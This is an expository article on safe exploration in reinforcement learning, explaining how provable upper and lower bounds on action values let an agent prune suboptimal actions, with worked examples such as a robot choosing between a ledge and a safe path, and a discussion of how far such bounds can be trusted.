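# Safe exploration by pruning provably suboptimal actions, and the limits of the bounds

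## Exploration, harm and the value of an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from experience. The agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. It is not told in advance which actions are good, so it has to try them, and some of those trials do harm. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without serious damage. One approach is pruning, in which the agent drops an action before trying it if someone can prove that the action is worse than an available alternative. Such a proof needs an exact definition of an action's value.

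### What an action is worth

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a) for taking a in s. For a delivery robot, the state might record its position and battery charge, and an action might be a turn or a step forward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

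A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return combines them into a single number:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that if every reward lies between 0 and some maximum Rmax, the return cannot exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), which is ten times Rmax when γ = 0.9. This is a very loose upper bound on what any action can achieve.

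Because the environment involves chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The theory therefore works with the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The optimal action value, Q*(s,a), is the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal state value, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions available in s. The Bellman optimality equation ties them together:

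V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a), where Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. V* appears on both sides of this definition, but the equations have a unique solution, as Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning*. They also note that an agent that always picks the best action according to V* follows an optimal policy. An agent that already knew Q* would not need to explore, because it could take the highest-valued action in every state.

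The gap of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the loss from taking a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. An agent that repeats a suboptimal action at every step loses more than its gap, because the losses add up.

### The ledge

Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a ravine. It can walk round, for a sure return of 10. It can also cross a narrow ledge, which is quicker and brings a return of 20 if the crossing succeeds. With probability p the robot falls, and the return is −100. These figures are total returns for the whole trip, so discounting needs no further attention. The ledge is worth

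20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

and walking round is worth 10. The ledge is therefore suboptimal exactly when 20 − 120p is less than 10, that is, when p exceeds 1/12, or about 8.3%. The threshold is low because success on the ledge gains only 10 over the safe path, while a fall costs 120 compared with a success.

| Chance of a fall, p | Value of the ledge | V* at the start | Gap of the ledge | Gap of walking round |
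|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/12 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

At p = 0.05 the ledge is the optimal choice, even though one crossing in twenty ends in a fall.

O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* describes a similar teaching example, the cliff-walking task, in which an agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step. Stepping onto the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The danger in this task lies in particular squares, whereas on the ledge it lies in a probability that the robot does not know.

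### Why agents explore, and what random exploration costs

A robot that always walks round will never learn anything about the ledge. If p is 0.01, the ledge is worth 18.8 and the robot gives up 8.8 on every trip without finding out. Agents explore to discover such missed rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. The paper explains that exploration is dangerous because the agent poorly understands the consequences of these actions. In a video game, the worst result is a lost life or a lower score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and an agent can also enter a state from which it cannot return.

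The most common exploration rule is ε-greedy. At each step the agent picks a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the random choice is uniform over all actions.

If an agent has ten actions, one of them catastrophic, and chooses uniformly at random 10% of the time, its random choices give the catastrophe a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance at every step. The chance of avoiding it for n steps is 0.99ⁿ. The probability that it has happened is about 50% after 69 steps, 63% after 100 steps and 99.996% after 1,000 steps.

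Exploring less only delays the catastrophe. With ε at 5%, the rate that Brorholt and colleagues chose for their experiments, the same agent would still cause it within 1,000 steps with a probability of 99.3%. At 1% the probability is 63%. These figures assume that the catastrophic action is available at every step, which is pessimistic for many tasks. If the agent explores at the original 10% but spends only one step in a hundred in a state that offers the action, the risk over 1,000 steps drops to about 10%. But training runs are usually much longer. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 400,000 actions on a simple video game, and a run of that length would contain about 40 catastrophes even at this lower rate.

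Learning does not fix this either, because the random choices ignore what the agent has learned. An agent with perfect knowledge of Q* would keep taking the catastrophic action as long as ε stayed above zero. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that randomness in the choice of actions can keep causing failures after learning has ended. On the ledge, suppose p is 0.2 and the robot has correctly learned to walk round. With ε at 10% and two actions to choose from, it still steps onto the ledge on 5% of its trips and falls on 1% of them. The average loss is 5% of the gap of 14, or 0.7 per trip, which would hardly show in a plot of the robot's performance.

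More deliberate exploration methods can be more dangerous. R-max, an algorithm that treats unexplored actions optimistically, would send the robot onto the ledge because the robot has no experience of it. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, neither ε-greedy nor R-max is designed to avoid dangerous situations. The paper adds that methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than scattered random moves, since consistently following a bad plan can take the agent further into danger.

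### Harm during learning and the quality of the result

Safe exploration concerns what happens while an agent is still learning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is concerned mainly with the final policy. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that trial and error does to the learning system or to any other system. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly does not explore safely, however well it eventually moves.

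Researchers do not agree on a single formal definition of safe exploration. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, limit the probability of catastrophic failure at every iteration of training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a separate cost signal and require the expected total cost to stay within a budget in every episode (a run from a starting state), though the agent may earn less reward than it could while it learns. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists about a dozen other approaches, from penalizing risk to copying an expert, and urges the field to define its goal precisely.

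Most of these criteria allow a little harm, but Abel and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one so harmful that the designer wants the agent never to take it. They distinguish such actions from suboptimal ones, which an agent may take in order to learn. A catastrophic action is orders of magnitude worse than an ordinary mistake. The designer decides which actions are catastrophic, and nothing in the MDP marks them. A return of −100 could represent a scratched casing or an injured bystander, and the Bellman equation would be the same for both.

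An experiment by the same group shows that an agent can learn a good final policy and still do much more harm than necessary while learning it. The group added a large penalty to Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, whenever the paddle exceeded a speed limit. One agent trained normally. For the other, a small program checked each action and blocked any that would break the limit. By the end of training, the normal agent had learned to avoid high speeds and performed almost as well on average as the protected agent. But its total return over the whole run was around five times worse, so comparing only the finished agents would miss most of the difference. This is a toy game with an artificial catastrophe, and the blocking program was given the speed limit from the start.

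The two concerns can also conflict. Brorholt and colleagues want a safe final policy, a high reward and few violations during training, and they warn that caution during training competes with the other two aims. An agent may rate an action as risky only because it has little data about it, and it will not get more without trying the action. Their method uses a shield, a filter that normally allows an action only if the agent can still keep the chance of a safety violation below a set level over a fixed number of steps. They found that a shield built on little data could block large areas that were in fact harmless, so they let random exploratory moves bypass it, accepting some danger during training to gain information.

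Knowledge from outside the trials can partly resolve this conflict. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent without any prior knowledge of its environment cannot avoid bad outcomes completely. Often a little knowledge is enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, where knowing very little about tigers is enough to tell which is safer. Engineers often hard-code such knowledge, for instance as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it becomes unrealistic for an agent that runs a power grid.

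Pruning uses prior knowledge, or knowledge from earlier and harmless trials, in a more systematic way. If the most that one action could achieve is less than what another action guarantees, the agent can discard the inferior action and still find an optimal policy. Even-Dar and colleagues developed this idea for learning agents mainly to save time, since the agent needs no further trials of a discarded action. Pruning can also make exploration safer, because the agent may never have to try the action at all. Suppose an engineer has inspected the ledge and can guarantee that at least one crossing in five will fail. The ledge is then worth at most −4 and walking round is worth 10, so the robot can rule out the ledge without trying it. The engineer does not need to know p exactly, because any guarantee that p is above 1/12 is enough. But if she can say only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.3,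 the value of the ledge could be anything from −16 to 17.6, so pruning cannot rule out either route and the robot remains free to try the ledge.

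## The test that rules an action out

The engineer could rule out the ledge because the most it could be worth, −4, was below the 10 that walking round guarantees. The same comparison works in any state of any MDP. It needs an upper bound U(s,a) and a lower bound L(s,a) for each action, two numbers that enclose the optimal action value, so that L(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a) ≤ U(s,a). The test removes action a in state s if

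U(s,a) < Lmax(s)

where Lmax(s) is the largest L(s,b) over all the actions b available in s. In other words, an action goes if even its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Another name for pruning is action elimination.

Some papers use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014), which credits the theorem to Bertsekas, states that an action cannot be optimal if a lower bound on its cost exceeds an upper bound on the optimal cost of the state. The paper adds that any valid bounds will work, so a designer can use specific knowledge of the task to set them.

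### Why the test keeps every optimal action

Let b be the action with the largest lower bound in s. If the test removes a, then

Q*(s,a) ≤ U(s,a) < L(s,b) ≤ Q*(s,b) ≤ V*(s)

The outer steps hold because the bounds are valid and V*(s) is the value of the best action. The strict inequality in the middle is the test. So a is strictly worse than b, and no optimal policy takes a in s. It also follows that the gap of a removed action is at least L(s,b) − U(s,a). For the ledge, the gap is at least 10 − (−4) = 14.

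If the bounds are valid, action b is never removed, because its upper bound cannot be below its own lower bound, which is the largest in the state. At least one action therefore remains in every state. If a program removes every action in a state, then U(s,b) must be smaller than L(s,b), so at least one of the bounds on b is wrong. This is a useful check that needs no extra work, but it catches only some errors, because two wrong bounds can easily be in the right order.

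The strict inequality matters when actions tie. At p = 1/12, the ledge and the walk are both worth exactly 10. If the engineer knew this, a test that used ≤ instead of < would remove both routes.

In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, Van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025) prove the same result for MDPs that may have infinitely many states. They also show that an action must be optimal if its lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound of every other action. An agent that finds such an action needs no more information to choose optimally in that state.

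The test concerns expected returns, so a removed action can still turn out better on a particular attempt. If p is 0.2, the ledge succeeds four times in five and then returns 20, twice as much as the safe route.

Removing suboptimal actions also leaves V* unchanged, because every state keeps its optimal actions. A program can therefore run the test again whenever it has tighter bounds, and each removal is permanent as long as the MDP does not change.

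### MacQueen's test

The idea comes from planning, where the program is given the transition probabilities and rewards and only has to compute the best policy. MacQueen (1965), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, showed how to find upper and lower bounds on V* with little computation. MacQueen (1967) then used them, in *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*, to remove actions permanently. The purpose was to save computer time, since evaluating a bad action during planning does no harm.

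MacQueen started from value iteration, a standard planning method. It begins with a guess v(s) for the value of every state and works out what each action would be worth if the guess were right:

q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The largest q(s,a) in each state, written qmax(s) here, becomes the new guess for that state. Repeating this step brings the guesses closer and closer to V*, but one cannot tell from the guesses alone how far they still are from it.

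The changes do. Let m be the smallest and M the largest value of qmax(s) − v(s) over all states. If no state's value rises by more than M in this step, none can rise by more than γM in the next one, because the rise enters the next step only through the discounted average over successor states. The step after that adds at most γ²M, and so on. The total rise from v to V* is therefore at most M + γM + γ²M + …, which equals M/(1 − γ). The same argument with m gives the lower bound:

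v(s) + m/(1 − γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ v(s) + M/(1 − γ)

Putting these bounds into the Bellman equation gives bounds on each action:

L(s,a) = q(s,a) + γm/(1 − γ) and U(s,a) = q(s,a) + γM/(1 − γ)

The pruning test then becomes very simple. It removes a in s if

qmax(s) − q(s,a) > γ(M − m)/(1 − γ)

The test rules out an action when its estimated value is below that of the current best action by more than a threshold, which depends on how unevenly the values changed across states in the latest update. If every state's value rose by the same amount, the threshold is zero, even if the values are still far from their final level. A planner can therefore often identify the best action long before it has an accurate estimate of that action's value.

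Suppose a delivery robot is either working or broken, and γ is 0.5. A working robot can drive slowly, which earns a reward of 4 and keeps it working. It can also drive fast, which earns 5 but breaks it half the time. A broken robot has only one action, a repair that has a reward of −10 and puts it back in working order. The planner starts with a guess of 0 for both states.

| | First step | Second step |
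|---|---|---|
| Guess v for working, broken | 0, 0 | 5, −10 |
| q of driving slowly | 4 | 6.5 |
| q of driving fast | 5 | 3.75 |
| q of repair | −10 | −7.5 |
| Change for working, broken | 5, −10 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Threshold γ(M − m)/(1 − γ) | 15 | 1 |
| Trailing action and its deficit | slow, by 1 | fast, by 2.75 |
| Removed | none | fast |

In the first step the planner uses only immediate rewards, so driving fast looks better, but the threshold of 15 is far too high to remove any action. The second step includes the cost of repairs. Driving fast is now worth at most 3.75 + 2.5 = 6.25 and driving slowly at least 6.5 + 1.5 = 8, so the planner can discard driving fast. Its new guesses, 6.5 and −7.5, are each still 1.5 below the true values of 8 and −6.

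The test takes more steps when the discount factor is closer to 1. With γ = 0.9, driving fast is behind by 5.75 in the second step, but the threshold is 9. The planner needs a third step, in which both values rise by exactly 3.15 and the threshold falls to zero.

MacQueen tried the bounds on a car-replacement problem from Ronald Howard's 1960 book. After 25 steps, the bounds were within 1.3% of the optimal value and the planner had reached the optimal policy. From the same start, ordinary value iteration's estimate was still 40.5% too low after 25 steps and 1.1% too low after 160. Adding the removal test cut the computation by a conservatively estimated 75%. This is a single small problem, but the bounds and the test add almost no computation because value iteration already produces the numbers they need.

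Grinold (1973) extended the method in *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems*, pointing out that linear programming and policy iteration, two other ways of solving MDPs, also produce suitable bounds easily. Hastings and Mello (1973) proposed a further test in *Tests for Suboptimal Actions in Discounted Markov Programming* and compared it with the earlier ones.

Sladký (2010), in *Identification of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, shows that if there are finitely many actions and only one optimal policy, the procedure removes all other actions in a finite number of steps. The threshold shrinks towards zero while each suboptimal action keeps a positive gap, so each eventually fails the test. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) also assumes a unique optimal policy when it uses a similar filter to obtain an exact answer from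 value iteration. If two actions tie for best, the test never removes either, which is harmless because both are optimal.

Exact planning still relies on removing actions. In *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) repeatedly solve an MDP approximately and discard actions that the solution proves suboptimal. If v is within e of V* in every state, and q(s,a) falls short of v(s) by more than (1 + γ)e, then no optimal policy uses a in s. Error in v(s) can account for at most e of the shortfall, and error in the successor values for at most γe, so a larger shortfall means that a is suboptimal in s. In the worst case, each round of their basic algorithm removes only one action. Choosing a reference policy at random in each round lowers the expected number of rounds from roughly the number of actions in the whole problem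 to roughly the number of states.

Some tests in this literature remove actions only temporarily. *Action Elimination Procedures for Modified Policy Iteration Algorithms* includes procedures that drop an action for a single iteration. *A Test for Nonoptimal Actions in Undiscounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* covers problems without a discount factor, where an action may return to the candidate set after one or more stages. When an action returns, a planner has to do a little more computation, but a robot using such a test to explore could end up executing the action. Safe exploration therefore needs tests that remove actions permanently.

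### What a surviving action can cost

An action may survive because it is optimal, or only because the bounds are too loose to remove it. The width of the bounds limits how bad it can be. Write w(s,a) for U(s,a) − L(s,a), the width of the interval around Q*(s,a). Let a be a surviving action and a* an optimal action in s. Since a survived, U(s,a) is at least L(s,a*). The gap of a is Q*(s,a*) − Q*(s,a), and therefore

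gap ≤ U(s,a*) − L(s,a) = w(s,a*) + w(s,a) − [U(s,a) − L(s,a*)] ≤ w(s,a*) + w(s,a)

The term in square brackets is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the total. A surviving action's gap is at most the width of its own interval plus the width of an optimal action's interval.

When the engineer knew only that p lay between 0.02 and 0.3, the value of the ledge lay between −16 and 17.6, an interval of width 33.6. The value of walking round was known exactly, so its interval had zero width, and the worse route can be at most 33.6 below the better one. Comparing the endpoints directly gives tighter bounds, with the ledge at most 26 worse than the walk and the walk at most 7.6 worse than the ledge. The width bound is looser, but it shows that if the intervals are narrow, every surviving action is nearly optimal, even if nobody knows which one is best.

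An agent that keeps choosing surviving actions can lose a little at every step. Suppose it follows a policy π, and let V^π(s) be the expected return of π from s. By the definition of the gap,

V*(s) = Q*(s,π(s)) + gap(s,π(s))

Q*(s,π(s)) and V^π(s) include the same immediate reward, so they differ only in what happens from the next state onwards. Subtracting V^π(s) from both sides gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = gap(s,π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,π(s)) [V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]

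The loss from s is the gap now plus the discounted average loss from the next state. That loss is in turn the gap there plus a further discounted loss. Continuing in this way gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = expected value of gap₀ + γ gap₁ + γ² gap₂ + …

where gap₀, gap₁ and so on are the gaps of the actions that the agent takes along the way. If no gap exceeds g, the total cannot exceed g + γg + γ²g + …, which is g/(1 − γ). Graur and colleagues derive the same limit by a different route.

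For the delivery robot with γ = 0.5, driving fast has a gap of 2.5, so a robot that always drives fast when it can could lose up to 2.5/0.5 = 5. The actual loss is 4, since the best policy is worth 8 from the working state and this policy is worth 4. The limit is higher than the actual loss because the robot spends some time under repair, where its only action has a gap of zero. A policy that took an action with the same gap at every step would reach the limit exactly.

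The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so small gaps can add up to a large loss in tasks with a long horizon. Even-Dar and colleagues account for this by stopping the learner once the interval of every surviving action is narrower than (1 − γ)/2 times the loss the designer will tolerate. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, the intervals must be narrower than 0.05. Surviving actions then have gaps below 0.1, and dividing by 1 − γ, which is also 0.1, gives a total loss below 1. They state the guarantee for the policy that picks the action with the best lower estimate, but the argument above extends it to any policy that uses only surviving actions.

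The bound also covers policies that choose actions at random, with each gap replaced by the average gap of the randomly chosen action. An agent that explores freely among the surviving actions therefore has a bounded expected loss while it is still learning. But the bound applies to an average of discounted rewards, so individual runs can go much worse.

### What "provably" can mean

The proof of the pruning test is short and undisputed, but it assumes that the bounds are valid. Researchers justify that assumption in very different ways.

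MacQueen's bounds always hold if the model's transition probabilities and rewards are correct. Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, prove equally certain bounds for a harder setting, where the agent cannot observe its state directly and the planner has time to examine only some of the possible futures. For each future step, they multiply the probability that the planner left out by the largest possible reward, and they add the results to the margin of error. If the planner ignores 3% of the probability at some step and rewards lie between −10 and 10, that step adds 0.3 to the margin. The guarantee requires the true probabilities of transitions and observations.

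Van Hulst and colleagues assume that the designer knows a set containing the true transition probabilities and rewards, though not their exact values, and they compute bounds that hold for every model in the set. The engineer's guarantee that at least one crossing in five fails defines such a set. If the true model lies outside the set, the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold. For example, if the engineer was wrong and p is really 0.05, the ledge is the optimal route, and the robot gives up 4 on every trip without ever discovering the mistake.

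Bounds that a learner computes from its own trials hold only with a stated probability, because any sample can be unrepresentative. Even-Dar and colleagues construct bounds that hold for all states, actions and times together with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, then in at least 95% of complete training runs the learner never removes an optimal action. In the remaining runs it may remove one without any warning. The risk of at most 5% covers the whole run, however many actions the learner prunes.

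Other guarantees depend on an unchecked assumption. In *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), the agent receives a signal after each action that indicates whether it may eliminate that action in that state. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q*, converges when combined with elimination, assuming the signal never marks an action for elimination if it belongs to an optimal policy. Even if the proof is sound, it may give no protection in a particular application, because a faulty signal could lead the agent to discard the best action. The signal also arrives only after the agent has taken the action, which is too late if a single trial is catastrophic.

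These differences are easy to miss because the same inequality appears in all of these cases, often with the word "guaranteed". Treating a 95% bound or an untested assumption as equivalent to a calculation from a known model would be misleading. Anyone who relies on pruning for safety should find out which facts about the world the bounds depend on and who has verified them.

### What removal does for safety

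Pruning makes exploration safer because the agent never executes a removed action. The agent with ten actions and 10% random exploration had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe at every step. If valid bounds remove the catastrophic action before training starts, that chance is zero, however long the agent trains and however randomly it explores. A penalty cannot achieve this, because the agent has to incur it at least once to learn from it.

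Ruling out an action protects the agent only if the agent is then blocked from taking it. In the exploration rule of van Hulst and colleagues, the designer sets a weight that controls how often the agent may still sample an action that appears suboptimal but whose bounds have not yet closed to a single value. Setting this weight to zero prunes the action. With any positive weight, the agent will sometimes take an action it has already proved inferior. That may be reasonable when the designer cares about learning speed and bad actions do little harm, but it gives up the protection that pruning provides.

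Pruning also removes an action only in a particular state, so the outcome may still be reachable in other ways. Pruning the ledge at the start of the trip does not stop the robot from reaching the same ravine by another path. Each dangerous action needs its own bounds in every state where it is available.

The test removes actions because they have a lower expected return, not because they are dangerous, so it will discard a slow but harmless route as well as a deadly one. If the engineer establishes that p is exactly 0.05, the test removes walking round, and the robot has to take the ledge despite the risk of falling.

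## Finding bounds before the agent acts

If a robot should not try the ledge, its designer has to find the bounds another way, such as an inspection like the engineer's. If she can guarantee that p, the chance of a fall, lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the ledge is worth between −52 and −4, and the test removes it before the robot tries it. If she can guarantee only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.6, the upper bound rises to 18.8 and the test does not remove the ledge. The lower bound is −52 in both cases, but pruning depends on the upper bound, so an inspection is useful if it rules out a low p.

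Designers can also find bounds by solving an easier version of the problem, drawing on a similar task, or studying what happened to other agents. Each method assumes something about the environment, and that assumption usually deserves more scrutiny than the calculation.

### Sets of possible models

The engineer's guarantee describes a set of MDPs, one for each p between 0.2 and 0.6. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) defines the general form of such a set, the bounded-parameter MDP, also called an interval MDP. All the MDPs in the set share states and actions, and the designer supplies a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability and reward.

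Their algorithm, interval value iteration, runs one pessimistic and one optimistic version of the Bellman equation. For action values, the form that van Hulst and colleagues use, the updates are

L(s,a) ← R⁻(s,a) + γ min Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) max_b L(s′,b)

U(s,a) ← R⁺(s,a) + γ max Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) max_b U(s′,b)

R⁻ and R⁺ are the ends of the reward interval. The outer min and max are taken over all probabilities that lie within their intervals and sum to 1. The pessimistic update uses the worst case for the environment, but the agent still picks its best action in the next state. With a discount factor below 1, L and U converge to fixed values as the updates are repeated. If the true MDP belongs to the set, Q* lies between these values.

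Finding the worst probabilities is easy. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that it is enough to rank the next states by their current values. The program gives each next state its minimum probability and then hands out what is left, starting with the worst state for L and the best state for U. Take a robot that drives through a doorway at the top of a staircase, and assume for simplicity that both updates use the same values for the next states:

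| Next state | Value | Probability interval | Used for L | Used for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 10 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stuck in the frame | 2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Down the stairs | −50 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average value | | | −4.4 | 9.2 |

The minimum probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. For L, 0.2 of that goes to the stairs and the other 0.2 to getting stuck. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a closed formula for this step.

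Uncertainty about one action can loosen the bounds on others. The delivery robot from the previous section earned 4 by driving slowly and 5 by driving fast, with γ = 0.5, and driving fast broke it half the time. Suppose the designer knows only that the chance of a breakdown is between 0.3 and 0.7. Driving fast is then worth between 4.1 and 6.9, driving slowly is worth exactly 8, and the test removes driving fast. If the chance could be as low as 0.1, the upper bound for driving fast is 8.57, and the test keeps it. The upper bound for driving slowly also rises, from 8 to 8.29, because a robot that drives slowly now might gain more by driving fast later, even though nothing about slow driving itself is uncertain.

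The designer can stop the updates early if every U(s,a) starts at the largest possible return, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Each update then lowers U or leaves it unchanged, and U is a valid upper bound after every update. Similarly, L can start at the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ, and each update then raises it or leaves it unchanged while keeping it a valid lower bound.

Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, show that without a discount factor, the usual proof of convergence fails and the interval of values may not exist. They restore convergence for the problem of reaching a set of desirable states, where the only reward comes on arrival.

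The calculation is well understood, but obtaining the intervals is harder. Data about other actions does not provide them. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which assigns the interval [0, 1] to every transition of an action that nobody has tried in a given state. For the ledge, this allows any value between −100 and 20. Narrowing that range before the agent acts requires knowledge about the ledge from a source other than crossing it.

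Software for "robust" planning often computes a different pair of bounds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, uses the worst probabilities in the intervals for both its lower and its upper value. Both converge to the worst-case value, which is what a guarantee requires, but neither can be used as U. With p between 0.01 and 0.6, both would approach −52 for the ledge, and comparing −52 with 10 would remove a route that might be worth 18.8.

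Dean and colleagues explain that the pessimistic calculation also yields a policy whose return is at least the lower bound in every MDP in the set, and that no other policy has a better guarantee. An agent can follow that policy from its first step.

### Frozen Lake and Cartpole

Van Hulst and colleagues tested bounds from model sets on two standard benchmarks. Their agent learns with Q-learning and ε-greedy exploration, but its exploratory choices are not uniform. They favour actions that might improve on Lmax, the best lower bound in the state. If an action's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between L and U, its expected improvement is

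(U − Lmax)² / (2(U − L))

and the agent samples actions in proportion to this number. An action with an exactly known value that offers no improvement gets a weight of zero.

This rule makes learning efficient, but it can increase the danger from a surviving action by making the robot choose it more often. With p between 0.01 and 0.6, the ledge gets a weight of 8.8²/(2 × 70.8), or about 0.55. Walking round gets zero because the robot already knows that route is worth 10. Every exploratory step would therefore put the robot on the ledge, whereas with ordinary ε-greedy only half of them would.

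In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Each move goes in the intended direction or slips to either side, with probability 1/3 each. The model set contained the map and the rewards. It ruled out impossible moves but allowed every possible move to have any probability between 0 and 1. Van Hulst and colleagues compare this to a human player who can see the layout but does not know how slippery the ice is.

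They compared three agents over 100 runs each. The first used ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning, the second computed the bounds once at the start, and the third did the same but also used its data to update them every 50 episodes. Every 25 episodes, they tested each agent's current policy, without exploration, on 100 attempts. Both agents with bounds reached the optimal policy much faster and more consistently than the ordinary one. The agent that updated its bounds was the fastest but needed more computation.

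The initial bounds could not have pruned any action in this task. At most one of the three possible results of a move is the goal, so the set includes a model in which the agent never reaches it. The lower bound on every action is therefore 0. Pruning an action requires its upper bound to be below another action's lower bound, which is impossible here because rewards are never negative. The agent that computed its bounds only once must have learned faster for other reasons, such as the sampling weights or the limits that the bounds placed on its value estimates. The experiment is good evidence that bounds can guide exploration, but it does not show that pruning protected the agent.

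In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for every time step the pole stays up. Van Hulst and colleagues assumed that the designer knows the physics except for one mass. They divided the continuous states into a finite number of cells, calculated the transition probabilities for each possible mass, and used the smallest and largest results as the ends of each interval. The resulting bounds are valid but looser than necessary, since the intervals also allow the mass to change from one state to the next. They again ran each agent 100 times, this time testing the policies every 100 episodes and updating the bounds every 500. The ranking was the same as in Frozen Lake, but updating the bounds helped less, which they attributed to the larger state space.

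Neither experiment measured safety. The published curves show how well the learned policy performed in separate tests, not how often the agent fell through the ice or dropped the pole while learning.

The agent that updated its bounds lost the guarantee that they enclose Q*. When it looks for the worst and best models in the set, it penalizes models that differ from the observed frequencies, with a weight λ that grows with the number of trials. Van Hulst and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bounds are certain to enclose Q* only when λ is zero, so the data have no influence, or when λ is infinite and the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. Any real agent that uses its data falls between these limits.

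Suppose that p for the ledge lies between 0.01 and 0.6, that its true value is 0.05, and that the first crossing ends in a fall, so the observed frequency of falls is 100%. A heavy penalty pulls the optimistic model towards p = 0.6, the upper bound drops towards −52, and the test removes a route that is actually worth 14. Van Hulst and colleagues warn that pruning with such bounds might be too aggressive. Their convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps sampling actions that appear suboptimal until their bounds close. In the experiments they set the weight of such actions to zero, so the proof does not cover the runs with updated bounds.

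### Known policies and easier problems

The value of any policy is a lower bound on V*, because the optimal policy does at least as well. If an engineer knows what a simple hand-written controller achieves, she has a lower bound on the value of the action it takes. In the ledge example, the value of walking round gave the lower bound of 10 that ruled out the ledge. Even a poor policy gives a valid bound, but a better one gives a higher bound, so the test can remove more actions.

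The designer can find an upper bound on the agent's return by solving an easier version of the problem. If the agent keeps all its options and gains an advantage, its best return cannot go down. El Shar and Jiang (2020) use information relaxation in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, where the advantage is knowledge of the future. An agent that learns every chance event before choosing its actions can do at least as well as one that doesn't.

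In the ledge example with p = 0.2, V* is 10. A robot that knew in advance whether it would fall would cross on the 80% of trips when it wouldn't and walk round on the rest. Its average return would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18, which is a valid but loose upper bound on V*.

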